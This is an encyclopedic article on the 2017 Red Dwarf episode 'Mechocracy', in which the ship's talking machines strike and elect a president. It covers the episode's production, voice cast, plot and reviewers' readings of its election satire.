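# "Mechocracy" (2017), the Red Dwarf episode in which the ship's machines strike and elect a president

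## What is "Mechocracy", and how was it made?

"Mechocracy" is the fourth episode of the twelfth series of the British science-fiction sitcom *Red Dwarf*. Doug Naylor wrote and directed it, and the channel Dave broadcast it on 2 November 2017. When the talking machines aboard a spaceship learn that the crew would leave them behind in an evacuation, they go on strike for equal rights and hold an election for a "Machine President". The candidates are Kryten, a robot servant, and Arnold Rimmer, a computer-generated copy of a dead man. Kryten's running mate is Dave Lister, the last human aboard, and Rimmer's is a vain humanoid descended from a cat.

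### The crew

Naylor created *Red Dwarf* with Rob Grant, and BBC Two showed eight series of it between 1988 and 1999. Dave revived it in 2009. The show is named after a mining ship belonging to the Jupiter Mining Corporation. Lister, the ship's lowest-ranking technician, smuggles a cat aboard and goes into suspended animation as a punishment. While he is there, a radiation leak kills everyone else. The ship's computer, Holly, waits three million years for the radiation to fall to a normal level before waking him. By then Lister is the last known human being, and the descendants of his cat have evolved into a humanoid species. One of them, known only as the Cat, still lives on the ship and cares mainly about his clothes. The series has no aliens, and many of its other characters are machines.

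Rimmer, Lister's bunkmate and immediate superior, caused the leak and died in it. Holly brought him back as a hologram, a computer-generated copy with his looks and personality, so that Lister would have a companion to keep him sane. Rimmer now leads the ship by default because everyone above him is dead. He holds on to the company's ranks and procedures because he has little else, but nobody aboard respects him for it.

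Kryten is a mechanoid, a humanoid service robot, whose job is cleaning. The Red Dwarf crew found him in the wreck of the *Nova 5*, where he was still looking after its human crew without noticing that they were skeletons. His makers programmed him to obey, and Lister taught him to disobey, which the show calls breaking programming. He found this hard, and in "Camille" (1991) he struggles to get out a single insult to Rimmer. CultBox's *Red Dwarf XII episode 2 review*, on an episode shown two weeks before "Mechocracy", points out that Kryten broke his programming long ago but still does all the menial jobs, and that Lister still orders him about despite having always encouraged his independence.

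The first scenes of "Mechocracy" play on this. According to Fandom's *RD*, a fan-written guide to the episode, Kryten has been sitting in the sleeping quarters for three hours, waiting for Lister to teach him the next part of a course in "Mechanoid Development". He tells Rimmer that the lesson is patience. Rimmer decides to teach it himself, hurries through the quotations, loses his temper and ends up mopping B Deck. Then Lister arrives and remembers that patience was last week's lesson. This week's is manipulation, and Kryten's exercise was to get somebody to do something they would not normally do. Kryten has outwitted Rimmer, but Rimmer is still his superior and sentences him to four weeks of mopping the Diesel Decks, which are five miles long.

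### The talking machines

Kryten is the most capable of the many machines aboard. The skutters, small wheeled robots, have done the ship's maintenance since the first series. Lifts and vending machines talk, and so does Talkie Toaster, whose purpose is to offer people toast and who keeps offering it after they refuse. Lister regards it as his nemesis. Its last appearance before "Mechocracy" was in "White Hole" (1991), in which the crew also had to manage without the ship's technology.

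An earlier episode, "The Last Day" (1989), had already explored why machines put up with serving people. Kryten's manufacturer sends a newer model to replace him, and he is due to shut down. He takes the news calmly because he believes in Silicon Heaven, where electronic equipment goes when it dies. When Lister tells him that it doesn't exist, Kryten replies that machines would hardly spend their lives serving people if they had no afterlife to look forward to. He treats the fact that the belief keeps machines obedient as proof that it is true. Later he disables his replacement by telling it that Silicon Heaven doesn't exist, then explains to the others that he was lying. Silicon Heaven comes up again in "Mechocracy", in a question to a candidate.

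Vending machines had a more uneven past. Fans fondly remember the one in the first series, voiced by the comedian Tony Hawks, who also warmed up the studio audience. But Ganymede & Titan's *Red Dwarf XII* (2017), a review on a long-running fan site, refers to the show's "chequered history" with appliances. Much of the trouble dates from series X in 2012. Taiwan Tony, a vending machine in that series, had a comic Asian accent that made some fans wince. The fifth episode, "Dear Dave", put Lister in a love triangle with two snack dispensers, numbers 23 and 34. One of them has always wanted to see around the corner, so he drags her along the corridor to please her. They topple over, and the others find him in what looks like a compromising position.

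Naylor had written "Dear Dave" at short notice after production problems forced him to drop his plan for the last two episodes, and the vending machines came into the script late. A writer at Ganymede & Titan called it arguably one of the three worst-received episodes of series X, and blamed a story that wandered in several directions. The reviewer at the blog Noiseless Chatter thought the characters had become puppets with nothing to do except pull faces, argue with machines and lust after women. The reviewer in Ganymede & Titan's *Red Dwarf X* called the plots a mess but thought the love triangle was perhaps the best set piece in the episode, since a man stuck in deep space with talking machines will naturally talk back, and even flirt. She wished the series had built up to it.

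After series X (2012), Naylor had doubts about giving vending machines another plot, but he went ahead because they suited the story and jokes of "Mechocracy". He also gave them a grievance against the whole crew and the means to act on it, whereas the machines in series X had wanted Lister's affection.

### Twelve scripts at once

The episode belongs to a block of twelve that makes up series XI and XII. The block was that large partly because Craig Charles, who plays Lister, had a steady part in *Coronation Street*. In Den of Geek's *Red Dwarf cast and co-creator interview*, he recalls refusing to give it up for only six episodes and telling Naylor to make twelve, which would surely be cheaper. Naylor agreed that it was cheaper. The other actors were also hard to gather in one place, and UKTV, the company behind Dave, wanted more episodes. Naylor announced both series to fans in 2015 at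 Dimension Jump, the *Red Dwarf* convention.

Naylor delivered the scripts in four batches of three, and he and Robert Llewellyn, who plays Kryten, agree in the same interview that all twelve were finished before filming began. This was new for the show. During series VI, scenes had arrived midway through rehearsal week, and Llewellyn remembers his lines vanishing from an autocue while Naylor rewrote them. Although "Mechocracy" was the tenth episode the cast had recorded in fourteen weeks, the early finish means that some version of its script must have existed by about November 2015, slightly before the politics of early 2016 that Llewellyn has named as its inspiration. Naylor could have revised it after that.

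Nobody had tried to make twelve episodes of *Red Dwarf* in a row before. According to *Production*, a page on the show's official site, the first six had gone well, with help from a new production partner, Baby Cow, but the team came back from a short Christmas break unsure whether they could keep up the pace. The second six began with "Siliconia", possibly the most elaborate and expensive episode the show had attempted, with a crowd of mechanoids in full costume and extensive location shooting. Llewellyn then fell ill during preparations for "Timewave", and technical trouble with its climax led to a long night. "Cured" came next, with a larger guest cast than usual, and "Mechocracy" followed a week later.

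### An episode that stays at home

"Mechocracy" was a much smaller production, set entirely on the ship with no guest actors on screen. Fans' accounts of the recording in Ganymede & Titan's *Red Dwarf XII* call it a "bottle episode", meaning one that uses only the regular cast and standing sets. The reasons were probably cost and fatigue, given what the team had just been through, although the plot would have kept the crew aboard anyway. Only the ship's machines can vote, and their strike needs a crew there to affect. In Den of Geek's *Red Dwarf XII episode 4 review*, Mark Harrison notes that the previous three episodes all had large guest casts and new locations, and argues that the show benefits from staying aboard because it returns to its four central characters.

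The cast recorded the episode in front of an audience at Pinewood Studios on Friday 19 February 2016, at the end of the week in which the show turned 28. A black curtain hid the sets until the audience had settled. The live scenes used only two sets, the bunk room and the science room. The rest of the ship appeared in inserts shot beforehand, which the crew played to the audience on screens. One spectator counted five live scenes and four inserts. Another, Stephen R. Fletcher, noticed machines with the mining company's logo beside the seating and assumed they were decoration, but reconsidered after seeing the inserts.

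Each live scene took two or three attempts. Jezz Harrison, who could sometimes overhear the crew's earpieces, gathered that the gallery cared most about pace. The crew repeated several scenes only to tighten the dialogue or restore a missing word. Recording still ended by about half past nine, apparently the earliest finish of the run. Several fans had feared a repeat of the episode "Dear Dave" once the vending machines took over the plot, but they went home relieved.

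One passage of the script had already been used at the recording of "Officer Rimmer", the fourth episode of series XI. Pete Martin, who attended both recordings, recognised it and supposed that Naylor had cut it from the earlier episode for length and could not bear to throw it away. In the passage, Rimmer wants to punish Lister for downloading unknown data straight into the ship's main computer. Lister already holds the lowest rank and cannot be demoted, so Rimmer promotes him to "Technician 2.5", dwells on how proud his gran would be, and demotes him again. The exchange fits "Mechocracy" well enough, since Rimmer later asks for power over every machine on the ship.

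### The voices

Three actors voice the vending machines. Daniel Barker voices number 402, which speaks for the others, and several smaller parts. Penelope Freeman voices number 403, and Oliver Maltman voices the rest. Barker had played four roles in series XI, and Freeman had voiced the lifts in "Officer Rimmer", according to Red Dwarf's *Casting* page. Playing 402 tied Barker with Tony Hawks for the record for playing different characters in the most episodes, which was five.

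The fourth voice was a surprise: David Ross, who played Kryten in 1988, when the character was a guest in one episode. Llewellyn took over when Kryten joined the regular crew, and Ross returned in 1991 as the voice of Talkie Toaster in "White Hole". By 2016 Ross had mostly retired, but he eagerly agreed to play the toaster again. He didn't have to travel, because he could record his lines at a BBC radio studio in Blackburn, in his native Lancashire. He could no longer remember the voice, so he first asked for a recording of his old performance. In one scene, Ross, as the toaster, talks to Llewellyn, his successor as Kryten.

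In Naylor's script, the toaster complains of gathering dust for twenty-six years, the actual time between the broadcasts of "White Hole" and "Mechocracy". That line does not appear in the finished episode, where Kryten puts the time at "nearly two decades".

### From recording to broadcast

After the last recording, on 9 March 2016, the team set series XII aside and spent the rest of the year finishing and releasing series XI. Viewers therefore waited more than twenty months for "Mechocracy". UKTV released each episode on its streaming service, UKTV Play, a week before the television broadcast. "Mechocracy" went online on the evening of 26 October 2017, the day Dave showed "Timewave", and Dave broadcast it at nine o'clock the following Thursday. It was the fourth of six episodes in both recording and broadcast order. Some confusion about its number persists because the *Mechocracy* page in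 Red Dwarf's official episode guide is headed "Episode 1", although the same page also lists it as the fourth.

The DVD and Blu-ray followed on 20 November, four days after the series ended. The discs include a making-of documentary, *The 28 Years Later Affair*, in which Ross appears at the Blackburn studio. They also include a short scene that Naylor cut from "Mechocracy". Lister packs to abandon ship as a computer virus spreads through its systems, while behind him the doors of his fridge, microwave and oven open and close by themselves and a voice repeats "TV on, TV off". In the episode as broadcast, viewers first see what the emergency means for the appliances when number 402 asks whether the vending machines are coming too.

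## What do the machines demand, and what do they get?

The emergency begins with what looks like a call for help from an unmanned craft falling into a supermassive black hole. Lister and the Cat are too absorbed in a video game called *Renegade Monks* to follow the safety rules, so they download the craft's data straight into the ship's main computer. The data is an SOS virus, a scam that targets "the deeply stupid" (quoted in CultBox's *Red Dwarf XII episode 4 review*, 2017). It locks the crew out of the controls and sets the ship drifting towards the same black hole. Kryten launches an anti-virus program but doubts that it will work in time, so he suggests abandoning ship in Starbug, a much smaller craft.

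He also picks the meeting place, beside the vending machines near the shuttle bay on G Deck, so the machines can see what the crew choose to save. The Cat brings dozens of suitcases, and Lister brings old recordings of zero-gravity football. According to the Red Dwarf guide on Fandom, number 402 then asks whether the vending machines will be leaving as well. The machines assume they will, and want to travel upright, in new boxes, with their manuals and extra layers of bubble wrap and styrofoam. Lister doesn't know what to say and refers them to Rimmer, who tells them very rudely that they are staying. According to TV Tropes' *Red Dwarf Season XII Mechocracy*, he explains that standard procedure is to let them go down with the ship.

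The machines are still arguing that they are essential personnel when the alarms stop. Kryten checks a monitor and finds that the virus has gone and the autopilot is taking the ship to safety. He works out that the ship's machines pooled their processing time to boost the anti-virus program. Some fans wondered how he knew this. One listener, commenting on Ganymede & Titan's *DwarfCast 93*, a podcast about the episode, suggested that Kryten is on the same wavelength as the other machines, possibly through the ship's wifi, and is also very good at guessing.

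TV Tropes and Flickering Myth's *Red Dwarf XII Episode 4 Review* (2017) both say the machines joined forces after learning the crew would leave them behind. If so, they were probably saving themselves, since they would have gone into the black hole with the ship. Rimmer had told them minutes earlier that they did not matter enough to take along, but they saved the crew's home too.

### The strike

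The Cat's nerves have suffered, so he asks 402 for a glass of milk. It refuses, and so do the machines next to it. He loses his temper and kicks 402, which warns him that there will be consequences. The vending machines announce a strike for equal rights only after this. The lifts join in, which cuts the crew off from the cargo bays. Soon the four crew members are sitting by candlelight in the sleeping quarters with no food, while the ship grows colder and the oxygen runs down. The vending machines can't move by themselves, so the skutters tow them back and forth past the door as they chant for machine rights.

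The Cat's kick is the only blow in the dispute. The show's appliances had been more aggressive in the past. The *Space Corps Database*, a guide on Red Dwarf's official site, calls vending machines "rarely dangerous" but lists one that fired cans at Rimmer and one that a deranged skutter had wired to the ship's self-destruct system. One viewer, commenting on Ganymede & Titan's *Let's Talk About Mechocracy (on Dave)* (2017), thought Naylor had missed an opportunity, because the machines could have made all sorts of mischief, like the tyrannical backup computer in the 1988 episode "Queeg", but "they just turned everything off".

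Turning everything off supports the machines' case better than mischief would have. They had told Rimmer that they were essential, and now he can see what the ship is like without their work. The shutdown also endangers Lister and the Cat, who would eventually suffocate. It would not suffocate Rimmer, a hologram, or Kryten, a mechanoid, who later compete for the machines' votes.

Nobody aboard asks whether the strikers are conscious. The show settled that long ago by giving its appliances personalities and making jokes about them. The *Space Corps Database* mentions a coffee machine that gossips and another that regards Rimmer as its nemesis. Red Dwarf's *Artificial Intelligence*, a feature on the same site, compares the IQ of most of the show's robots to that of "an especially dumb glass of water", a joke that assumes they have minds. Rimmer can leave the machines behind without denying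 this, as long as he ranks them below the crew.

### Who wanted a president?

By now the dispute is about much more than packing materials. The machines had argued for a place in the evacuation on the grounds that they were essential, which was risky because it would protect a machine only while the crew needed it. Equal rights would not depend on usefulness, but none of the published accounts of the episode records which rights the strikers want. They eventually go back to work in return for a representative, which is a smaller and more definite concession.

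The sources disagree about whose idea it was for the machines to have a representative. In Fandom's account, the fullest, Kryten goes to reason with the strikers and returns with their offer to restore all the ship's functions if one of the crew officially represents them. Rimmer puts himself forward, Kryten stands against him, and the machines insist on an election. In Earl Green's entry in theLogBook, an online episode guide, the machines also demand a representative, and according to Flickering Myth they demand a voice along with equal rights. TV Tropes credits the idea to Rimmer, who convinces the machines that equal rights will work only if they elect one of the humanoid crew.

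A speech that CultBox quotes may explain the difference. Rimmer asks whether it isn't time "that machines were given a voice", then tells Kryten to shut up when he tries to speak. A viewer who remembered that speech might well credit Rimmer with the whole scheme. The other version, in which the strikers name their own terms, has more support and makes them shrewder. Their terms are still modest, because in both Fandom's and TV Tropes' versions the representative has to come from the crew. So 402, which has been speaking for the machines since the shuttle bay, moderates the candidates' debate and does not stand.

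The two sides also seem to have different jobs in mind. The synopsis in Red Dwarf's *Complete Guide* describes electing someone to look after the machines' rights. Rimmer wants the post because he thinks it would give him total and permanent control of the ship, and Tessier, in *Review Red Dwarf XII Ep 4 Mechocracy* (2017), describes the contest in the same way. The machines run everything aboard, so anyone who could give them orders would control the ship. But a representative would normally take instructions from the machines, which Rimmer has no intention of doing.

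### Feet and freedom

Rimmer tells the Cat that they will scheme, lie and make false promises about updates and warranties. He then tours the ship, offering the dispensing machines restocks, new buttons and feet.

Rimmer's offer of feet is clever. The machines had needed the crew to box them up and carry them to Starbug, and they had to be towed in their own protest march. Rimmer tells them that with feet they could flee during a red alert, and could also dance. Although he had refused to evacuate them, his is the only campaign promise on record that deals with evacuation.

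Kryten makes his main offer in the debate, when 402 asks how he would change the machines' lives. He says he will help them break their programming, as Lister helped him, so that they can become more independent and grow beyond what their makers intended. This is far more ambitious than new buttons, which would only make a dispenser better at dispensing. Yet the strikers have already disobeyed a good deal without a teacher. 402 refused the Cat's order for milk with no apparent difficulty, whereas Kryten once struggled to produce a single insult. Kryten's own example also makes his offer less convincing. Although he is the ship's most liberated machine, he was mopping the Diesel Decks on Rimmer's orders when the yellow alert came up at the start of the crisis.

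Mark Harrison's review for Den of Geek calls the election "a political solution to a logistical problem". He argues that Rimmer's side knowingly makes promises it won't keep, while Kryten's side makes promises it can't keep. He points out that Kryten never seems to know how he would evacuate the machines in another emergency, and that equal rights might be impossible in practice.

Harrison is plainly right about Rimmer, who says as much to the Cat. He is also right about the logistics, since Starbug could hardly carry every dispenser and a lift can't be packed up. But "can't" is not quite fair to what Kryten says. According to the accounts, he pledges to help machines break their programming, and he might slowly manage it, since Lister did the same for him. But he doesn't promise to take the machines along in an evacuation, so he could do everything he promises in the debate and still leave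 them behind the next time the alarm sounds.

### Why would any machine vote for Rimmer?

Jonathan Capps, reviewing the episode for Ganymede & Titan, enjoyed the election but thought its premise was a stretch because Naylor gives the machines no real reason to accept anyone except Kryten, who is a machine himself. A reader replied that the machines are on strike because they have no rights or voice, so it makes sense for them to want a vote. A campaign forces the candidates to make promises, and the machines can hold the winner to them.

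The reply explains why the machines would want an election, but not why Rimmer does so well in it. Neither Capps nor the reader mentions a better reason for the machines to hesitate over Kryten, which is that he was going to leave them behind too. He suggested abandoning ship and arranged for the crew to gather right in front of the vending machines, and no account describes him asking what would happen to the machines. To 402, he may look more like a member of the crew than a fellow machine.

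Rimmer told the machines to their faces that they were not coming, yet he draws level with Kryten in the focus groups. In the same discussion where one viewer had wanted more mischief from the strikers, viewers listed machines that could surely never vote for him, including the vending machine from "Only the Good..." (1999). Tessier's unflattering explanation is that the vending machines are stupid and will vote for anything sugar-coated enough. The episode gives this some support, but its joke about gullibility applies to voters in general and doesn't affect whether the machines' complaint is just.

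None of the accounts of the episode mentions a fixed term for the president or a way to remove one. The machines' real safeguard is their ability to strike, which they already had before the election.

### Does the episode forget their cause?

A listener commenting on Ganymede & Titan's *DwarfCast 102*, a later podcast about the series, argued that machine equality goes "almost completely ignored by the main characters" once the campaign is under way, and that the candidates care about beating each other instead. He was answering a complaint that "Mechocracy" had too much social commentary. He thought it had hardly any, since it mocks campaigning and takes no position on the issues.

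The neglect of the machines' demands can be defended as part of the mockery, since candidates who forget what an election is for are a fair target. The machines themselves remember, and the subject survives the campaign if only because 402, a vending machine, keeps raising it. 402 uses its role in the debate to ask how the machines' lives would change, and Kryten's answer addresses that question.

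The defence is weaker after the vote. Kryten wins, the ship's functions return to normal, and the story moves on to the Cat's reading glasses and his revenge on Rimmer. Flickering Myth's reviewer, who otherwise loved the episode, complained that it wrapped up the election by crowning Kryten "and that was that". Fandom describes a rapturous victory speech, but a listener to DwarfCast 93 suggested that an acceptance speech was perhaps the one thing missing from the second half. Any speech must be short, and no account has Kryten announcing any rights. A satire on campaigning can reasonably end with the vote, but the machines went on strike for rights that were supposed to follow it.

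### The other machine revolt

Two weeks before "Mechocracy", the TV channel Dave showed "Siliconia", which features a much rougher attempt at freeing machines. The Mechanoid Intergalactic Liberation Front captures the crew and welcomes Kryten as a rescued slave. According to CultBox, the militants send him to a therapy group for "robot slave survivors" and suggest that he considers his crewmates friends only because of Stockholm syndrome, the attachment that some hostages form to their captors. They also move the minds of Lister, Rimmer and the Cat into mechanoid bodies and make them do the chores they used to give Kryten, with Lister having to make sugar puff sandwiches.

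The militants have servants of their own. Older mechanoids, the Mark 2s, do the manual work in the engine room that powers the ship, while the Mark 3s live in comfort upstairs. Lister tells Kryten that he was never a slave and has always been one of the crew, but Kryten changes his mind only when he learns about the engine room. Ganymede & Titan's reviewer thought this was a shame, because the conversation had dealt so well with Kryten's awkward position in the crew. The mechanoids become equal only when their ship runs into an automatic update station, which upgrades all of them at once.

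The dispensing machines behave more decently. They imprison no one and show no wish to make the crew serve drinks. The militants want to reverse the old order and put themselves at the top, while the strikers are willing to go on working for the crew if somebody will listen to them. No update station arrives to make them equal.

The comparison is less flattering to Kryten, who rejects his liberators in "Siliconia" because they live off the labour of machines they consider inferior. In "Mechocracy" he is the superior model, with a seat on Starbug, and he takes up the cause of the machines that serve the drinks only after they strike.

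### President Kryten

Capps had expected the story to cancel the result and return life aboard to normal, so Kryten's victory surprised him. He called it a rare and permanent shift among the crew, but wondered whether later episodes would do anything with it.

The clearest effect of Kryten's election is to keep Rimmer from taking over the ship, which is why Lister joined Kryten's campaign. The machines end their strike in exchange for an official representative who is himself a machine. Talkie Toaster casts the deciding vote on the understanding that it will return to the sleeping quarters, but it is still in the garbage hold in the final scene. A reader of Capps's review thought that Kryten had been lying to the toaster all along, as a last exercise from his course in manipulation.

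Plot summaries of the last two episodes of series XII, "M-Corp" and "Skipper", and of the 2020 feature-length special *The Promised Land* do not mention Kryten's presidency, although the special's story would have given him plenty to do as president. In it, Lister restarts Holly, the ship's computer, from an old disc that holds none of his memories. Holly concludes that an almost empty ship serves no purpose and gives the crew seven days to leave before he destroys it. Lister, Rimmer, the Cat and Kryten escape in Starbug, and the summaries do not mention them taking the vending machines.

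## How does the episode mock elections?

The campaign is absurdly lavish for an election among one ship's machines. Both candidates form parties and broadcast advertisements, Kryten wears a suit, and the production team made hundreds of election posters, according to the Red Dwarf guide on Fandom. Jonathan Capps, reviewing the episode for Ganymede & Titan, couldn't see why the crew would bother with party names and printed material, but he was enjoying himself too much to mind.

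### Parties and running mates

Kryten and Lister run as the Independent Future Party, and Rimmer and the Cat as the Lovely Fluffy Liberal Alliance Party. Kryten's party name is loosely related to his pledge to make machines more independent. Rimmer's only makes him sound gentle, shortly after he was ready to let the voters go down with the ship. Tessier misremembers the first party as the "United Future Party", a name that would have suited it equally well.

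Both names could remind British viewers of real parties, the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, and the 1980s alliance of Liberals and Social Democrats. The episode's parties resemble the real ones only in name. One commenter on Ganymede & Titan was glad that the names were "pretty much just names", having dreaded seeing Kryten become the ship's equivalent of Nigel Farage, the Independence Party's leader.

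Each candidate also has a running mate, as in an American presidential election. Lister joins Kryten willingly, but Rimmer has to blackmail the Cat. While the crew were packing to abandon ship, Rimmer saw the Cat try on reading glasses from another crewman's quarters and find that he could read the small print in a magazine. Rimmer threatens to tell the others and offers him a share of the power and glory. The Cat hates Rimmer, but agrees and goes off to change into his "smear gear".

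Capps thought the glasses were too obviously there to serve the plot. Lister and Kryten are the only two of the four who would naturally team up, so Naylor needed a reason to put the other two together. A listener commenting in 2021 on Ganymede & Titan's *DwarfCast 133*, a commentary on the episode, objected instead that if the Cat cared what people thought of him, he would never wear half his outfits. But a listener to DwarfCast 93 had already defended the idea in 2017, arguing that the Cat gets upset whenever he has to wear something merely functional, so glasses would shame him by his own standards.

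After the election, the Cat confesses to Lister that he needs glasses, and Lister doesn't mind at all. The Cat could have escaped Rimmer's campaign at any time by telling the truth. He has been reading and learning with the glasses, and is even getting cleverer, but he destroys them in a blender because they aren't cool.

### The attack advertisements

Rimmer broadcasts the first campaign film, which presents him as a statesman and war hero and then questions Kryten's sanity. Kryten doesn't want to respond with an attack of his own, but Lister persuades him to, according to TV Tropes. Naylor built both films largely from clips of old episodes, and most of the clips meant something quite different in the original episodes.

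| Target | What the voters see | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Kryten | He raises his middle finger | He was retrieving microscopic robots in "Nanarchy" (1997) |
| Kryten | He bangs his head against a wall | He was recovering from an attack in "Quarantine" (1992) |
| Kryten | He splutters incoherently | He was learning to insult Rimmer in "Camille" (1991) |
| Rimmer | He looks smug in glasses | He had briefly boosted his intelligence in "Holoship" (1992) |
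| Rimmer | He wails in a gingham dress | He had a virus that drives holograms mad in "Quarantine" (1992) |
| Rimmer | He sneers | Someone had just insulted him in "Siliconia" (2017) |

The clip from "Camille" is the most unfair of these. It shows Kryten breaking his programming, which he will offer to help the voters do, but Rimmer presents it as a fit of madness. Kryten's film is little kinder, since it uses an illness against Rimmer. It also shows Rimmer wearing glasses, while Rimmer is blackmailing his own running mate for wearing them.

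Some of the charges are true, however. Kryten did wait on the skeletons of his old crew, and in the film, as quoted by CultBox, Rimmer asks whether voters mind that Kryten "can't tell the difference between the living and the dead". The Cat reminds them that Lister broke company law by smuggling an unquarantined animal aboard. The Cat is descended from that animal's kittens, so he would not exist if Lister had obeyed the law.

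Kryten's film interrupts Rimmer's tour of the ship. In it, Kryten calls Rimmer a maniac who caused the radiation leak, wiped out the crew and has killed himself twice. Fans debated the second death. One listener commenting on DwarfCast 133 thought Naylor probably meant "Timeslides" (1989), in which Rimmer briefly comes back to life and blows himself up. Others wondered whether it referred to the Rimmer of series VIII (1999), whose fate the show never explained.

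Lister, Kryten's running mate, then launches into a tirade, and Kryten cuts him off with the words "I'm Kryten 2X4B and I approve this message" (quoted in Den of Geek). Both films use this formula. American law requires candidates for federal office to state their approval in their own broadcast advertisements, partly to discourage smears by making them take responsibility. The setting is more British, since parties in the United Kingdom can't buy television advertising and get free broadcasts instead.

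Rimmer is outraged that anyone would run a smear campaign against him. One listener to DwarfCast 93 thought Naylor could have gone further by giving Rimmer a proper scandal, in which the vending machine from "Only the Good..." (1999) tells the media what he is really like.

### Migrants, faith and unsaved documents

On his tour, Rimmer meets a dispensing machine that is worried about others arriving from P Deck and B Deck because "they know our serving programmes are free" (CultBox). This echoes the familiar complaint that migrants come for free public services. The joke is better because vending machines can't move, so the others could hardly arrive unless someone gave them feet, which Rimmer is promising to do. Capps was relieved when Kryten's film interrupted what might have become an awkward conversation about immigration. The interruption also spares Rimmer from taking a position.

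At the start of the debate, 402 announces that neither candidate has seen the questions. It first asks Rimmer whether he believes in Silicon Heaven. He says he does, as a politician might profess whatever faith the voters hold. He also has a practical reason to encourage the belief, since it keeps machines obedient.

The episode also mocks Kryten. He begins a story with "I met a dispensing machine the other day", much as politicians often mention an ordinary voter they just met whose problem helps them make their point. But he does go on to say what he would do for the machines.

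In the third question, 402 asks Rimmer whether deleting a document is murder, or whether a document is "not yet a fully formed file until it's saved". This resembles the abortion debate over when a developing human life acquires the moral status of a person, with saving in place of birth. Den of Geek's Mark Harrison describes Rimmer holding forth on whether a document becomes a file before it is saved or after it is printed, but Rimmer actually answers that he personally believes exactly what 402 believes. 402 doesn't give an opinion for him to agree with in any account of the scene.

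Reviewers and fans disagreed about whether this joke belonged in the show. Capps found it funny and fairly clever, but wasn't sure he wanted *Red Dwarf* to make jokes about abortion, and thought the show was increasingly taking on subjects that made many fans uncomfortable. Sophie Davies of CultBox didn't object to the subject. She found Rimmer's reply "a little on the nose" but thought Chris Barrie's delivery saved it. A viewer commenting on Ganymede & Titan found the question slightly out of place but not offensive, and thought the xenophobic vending machine was a better joke about modern politics.

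That viewer is probably right. The complaint about P Deck suits a machine that does nothing but serve drinks, and it makes the complainer ridiculous. Vending machines have no obvious interest in unsaved documents, so the question sounds borrowed from an American debate. It mainly serves to trap Rimmer, who escapes without taking either side.

### The toaster's price

After the debate, the focus groups show the candidates tied. Kryten tells Lister that only one swing deck is left, M Deck, where the garbage hold is. American presidential elections often depend on a few swing states, and Naylor parodies this by making the ship's election depend on one toaster.

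Lister can't stand Talkie Toaster, which makes him about the worst person to ask for its vote. It tricks him into saying "toast" first, and he is soon listing all the bread products he doesn't want, much as he did in "White Hole". The viewer who had preferred the xenophobic machine pointed out, in the same comment on Ganymede & Titan, that Lister ought to be flattering the toaster at this point.

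The toaster will vote for Kryten if it can leave the hold, return to the sleeping quarters and serve toast again. Lister must also eat eleven slices every morning (CultBox). None of the accounts mention it asking about equal rights. Lister reluctantly agrees to the toaster's terms, so Kryten becomes president.

Lister's side wins the election by answering one smear with another and then buying the decisive vote, while the Cat is on the losing side. This is hard to reconcile with Nick Joy's claim, in Sci-Fi Bulletin's review of *Red Dwarf XII*, that the Cat and Lister don't know how to play the political game but succeed by being better people.

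The winning campaign may not keep its promise to Talkie Toaster in return for his vote. In the last scene, Lister is relaxing in the sleeping quarters with *Renegade Monks*, and no toaster is in sight. The Cat comes in and says he has locked Rimmer in the garbage hold for a week as revenge for the blackmail. Talkie Toaster is still in the hold, repeatedly asking Rimmer whether he would like some toast.

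Capps took this for a loose end, part of a slightly abrupt ending of the kind he had come to expect from the newer episodes. An account by Alisdair Green, a fan in the studio audience, gives him some support. Green wrote for Ganymede & Titan that he and others suspected a missing scene near the end, because the characters moved on to the final scene without showing or mentioning a resolution. He was avoiding spoilers and didn't say what was unresolved. The DVD's only deleted scene from the episode comes from the evacuation, but Ganymede & Titan, reviewing the discs, suspected that the selection was incomplete.

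The other explanation is that Kryten never meant to keep his word. A reader of Capps's review argued that the first scenes in later series of *Red Dwarf* always matter later on, and this episode begins with Kryten practising manipulation. Another member of the studio audience, Dan Pendleton, noticed that the opening establishes a trait that becomes important (Ganymede & Titan). Capps had spent his first viewing expecting to learn that Kryten had planned the whole crisis to seize power. No such reveal came, but he allowed that the opening might matter in a subtler way than usual.

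Robert Llewellyn's account of the episode makes this more plausible. According to Fandom, he says in the DVD documentary that one starting point was the idea of Kryten giving up his honesty and decency and becoming a "lying scumbag" like Rimmer. Cheating a toaster out of its reward would fit that idea.

Even so, the script does little to point out Kryten's broken promise to the toaster. In the mopping joke, Lister explains what Kryten has done and Kryten looks horrified, but nobody explains anything about the toaster, and Kryten isn't shown gloating over it. The last joke also needs Rimmer and the toaster in the same room, which is reason enough for Naylor to leave the toaster where it was. The broken promise may well be an accident of plotting, but it still suits the satire because the toaster has already voted and has nothing left to bargain with.

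### What was Naylor aiming at?

In the documentary, according to Fandom, Llewellyn traces the episode to the politics of early 2016. He mentions Europe's migrant crisis and the argument over whom to admit, which Naylor decided to give to the vending machines. The early American presidential race also influenced the episode, because the candidates were already attacking each other so personally.

The cast recorded "Mechocracy" on 19 February 2016, ten days after Donald Trump won the New Hampshire primary but months before the Republicans nominated him in July. The day after the recording, David Cameron, then prime minister, announced the date of the referendum on leaving the European Union, which took place in June. Naylor could have been thinking about Trump as a candidate, or about a referendum that people knew was coming, but he couldn't have been mocking the results.

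When Dave showed the episode in 2017, some commentators linked it to recent British campaigns. In Den of Geek, Mark Harrison joked that Rimmer and the Cat seemed ready to paint a promise of 350 million "dollarpounds", the show's currency, on the side of the ship. He was alluding to the Leave campaign's bus, which advertised the £350 million a week that Britain supposedly sent to the European Union. The comparison is a good one, but the bus first appeared in May 2016, too late to have been Naylor's model. Ganymede & Titan introduced its podcast on the episode as "strong and stable", a Conservative slogan from the 2017 general election.

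Comparisons with Cameron himself are easier to defend, since he was in office when Barrie played the role. Harrison heard "Cameron-esque pomp" in his performance. Joy thought Rimmer was half Cameron and half Alan B'Stard, the crooked Conservative MP in the sitcom *The New Statesman*, and was reminded of Barrie's years on the satirical puppet show *Spitting Image*. Harrison added that the episode was more than "one-sided Tory bashing", because Kryten's promises don't survive much scrutiny either.

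Davies had worried that a political satire recorded before such large events would already feel old, but found it "pretty timeless" because most of the jokes are about politicians who lie and make promises they won't keep. Tessier thought the targets had dated a little, though people were still arguing about Brexit and abortion. He thought the results of 2016 had improved one joke, because voters who would believe anything now seemed more tragically funny.

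### Social commentary or election parody?

Among the fans who attended the recording, Pete Martin called the episode "light-satire", while Jezz Harrison found plenty of social commentary in it and thought it was neither preachy nor dull (Ganymede & Titan). In 2019, a listener to DwarfCast 102 doubted that *Red Dwarf* needed political commentary. He allowed that "Meltdown" (1991) arguably had a message about war, but felt that it made its point less bluntly.

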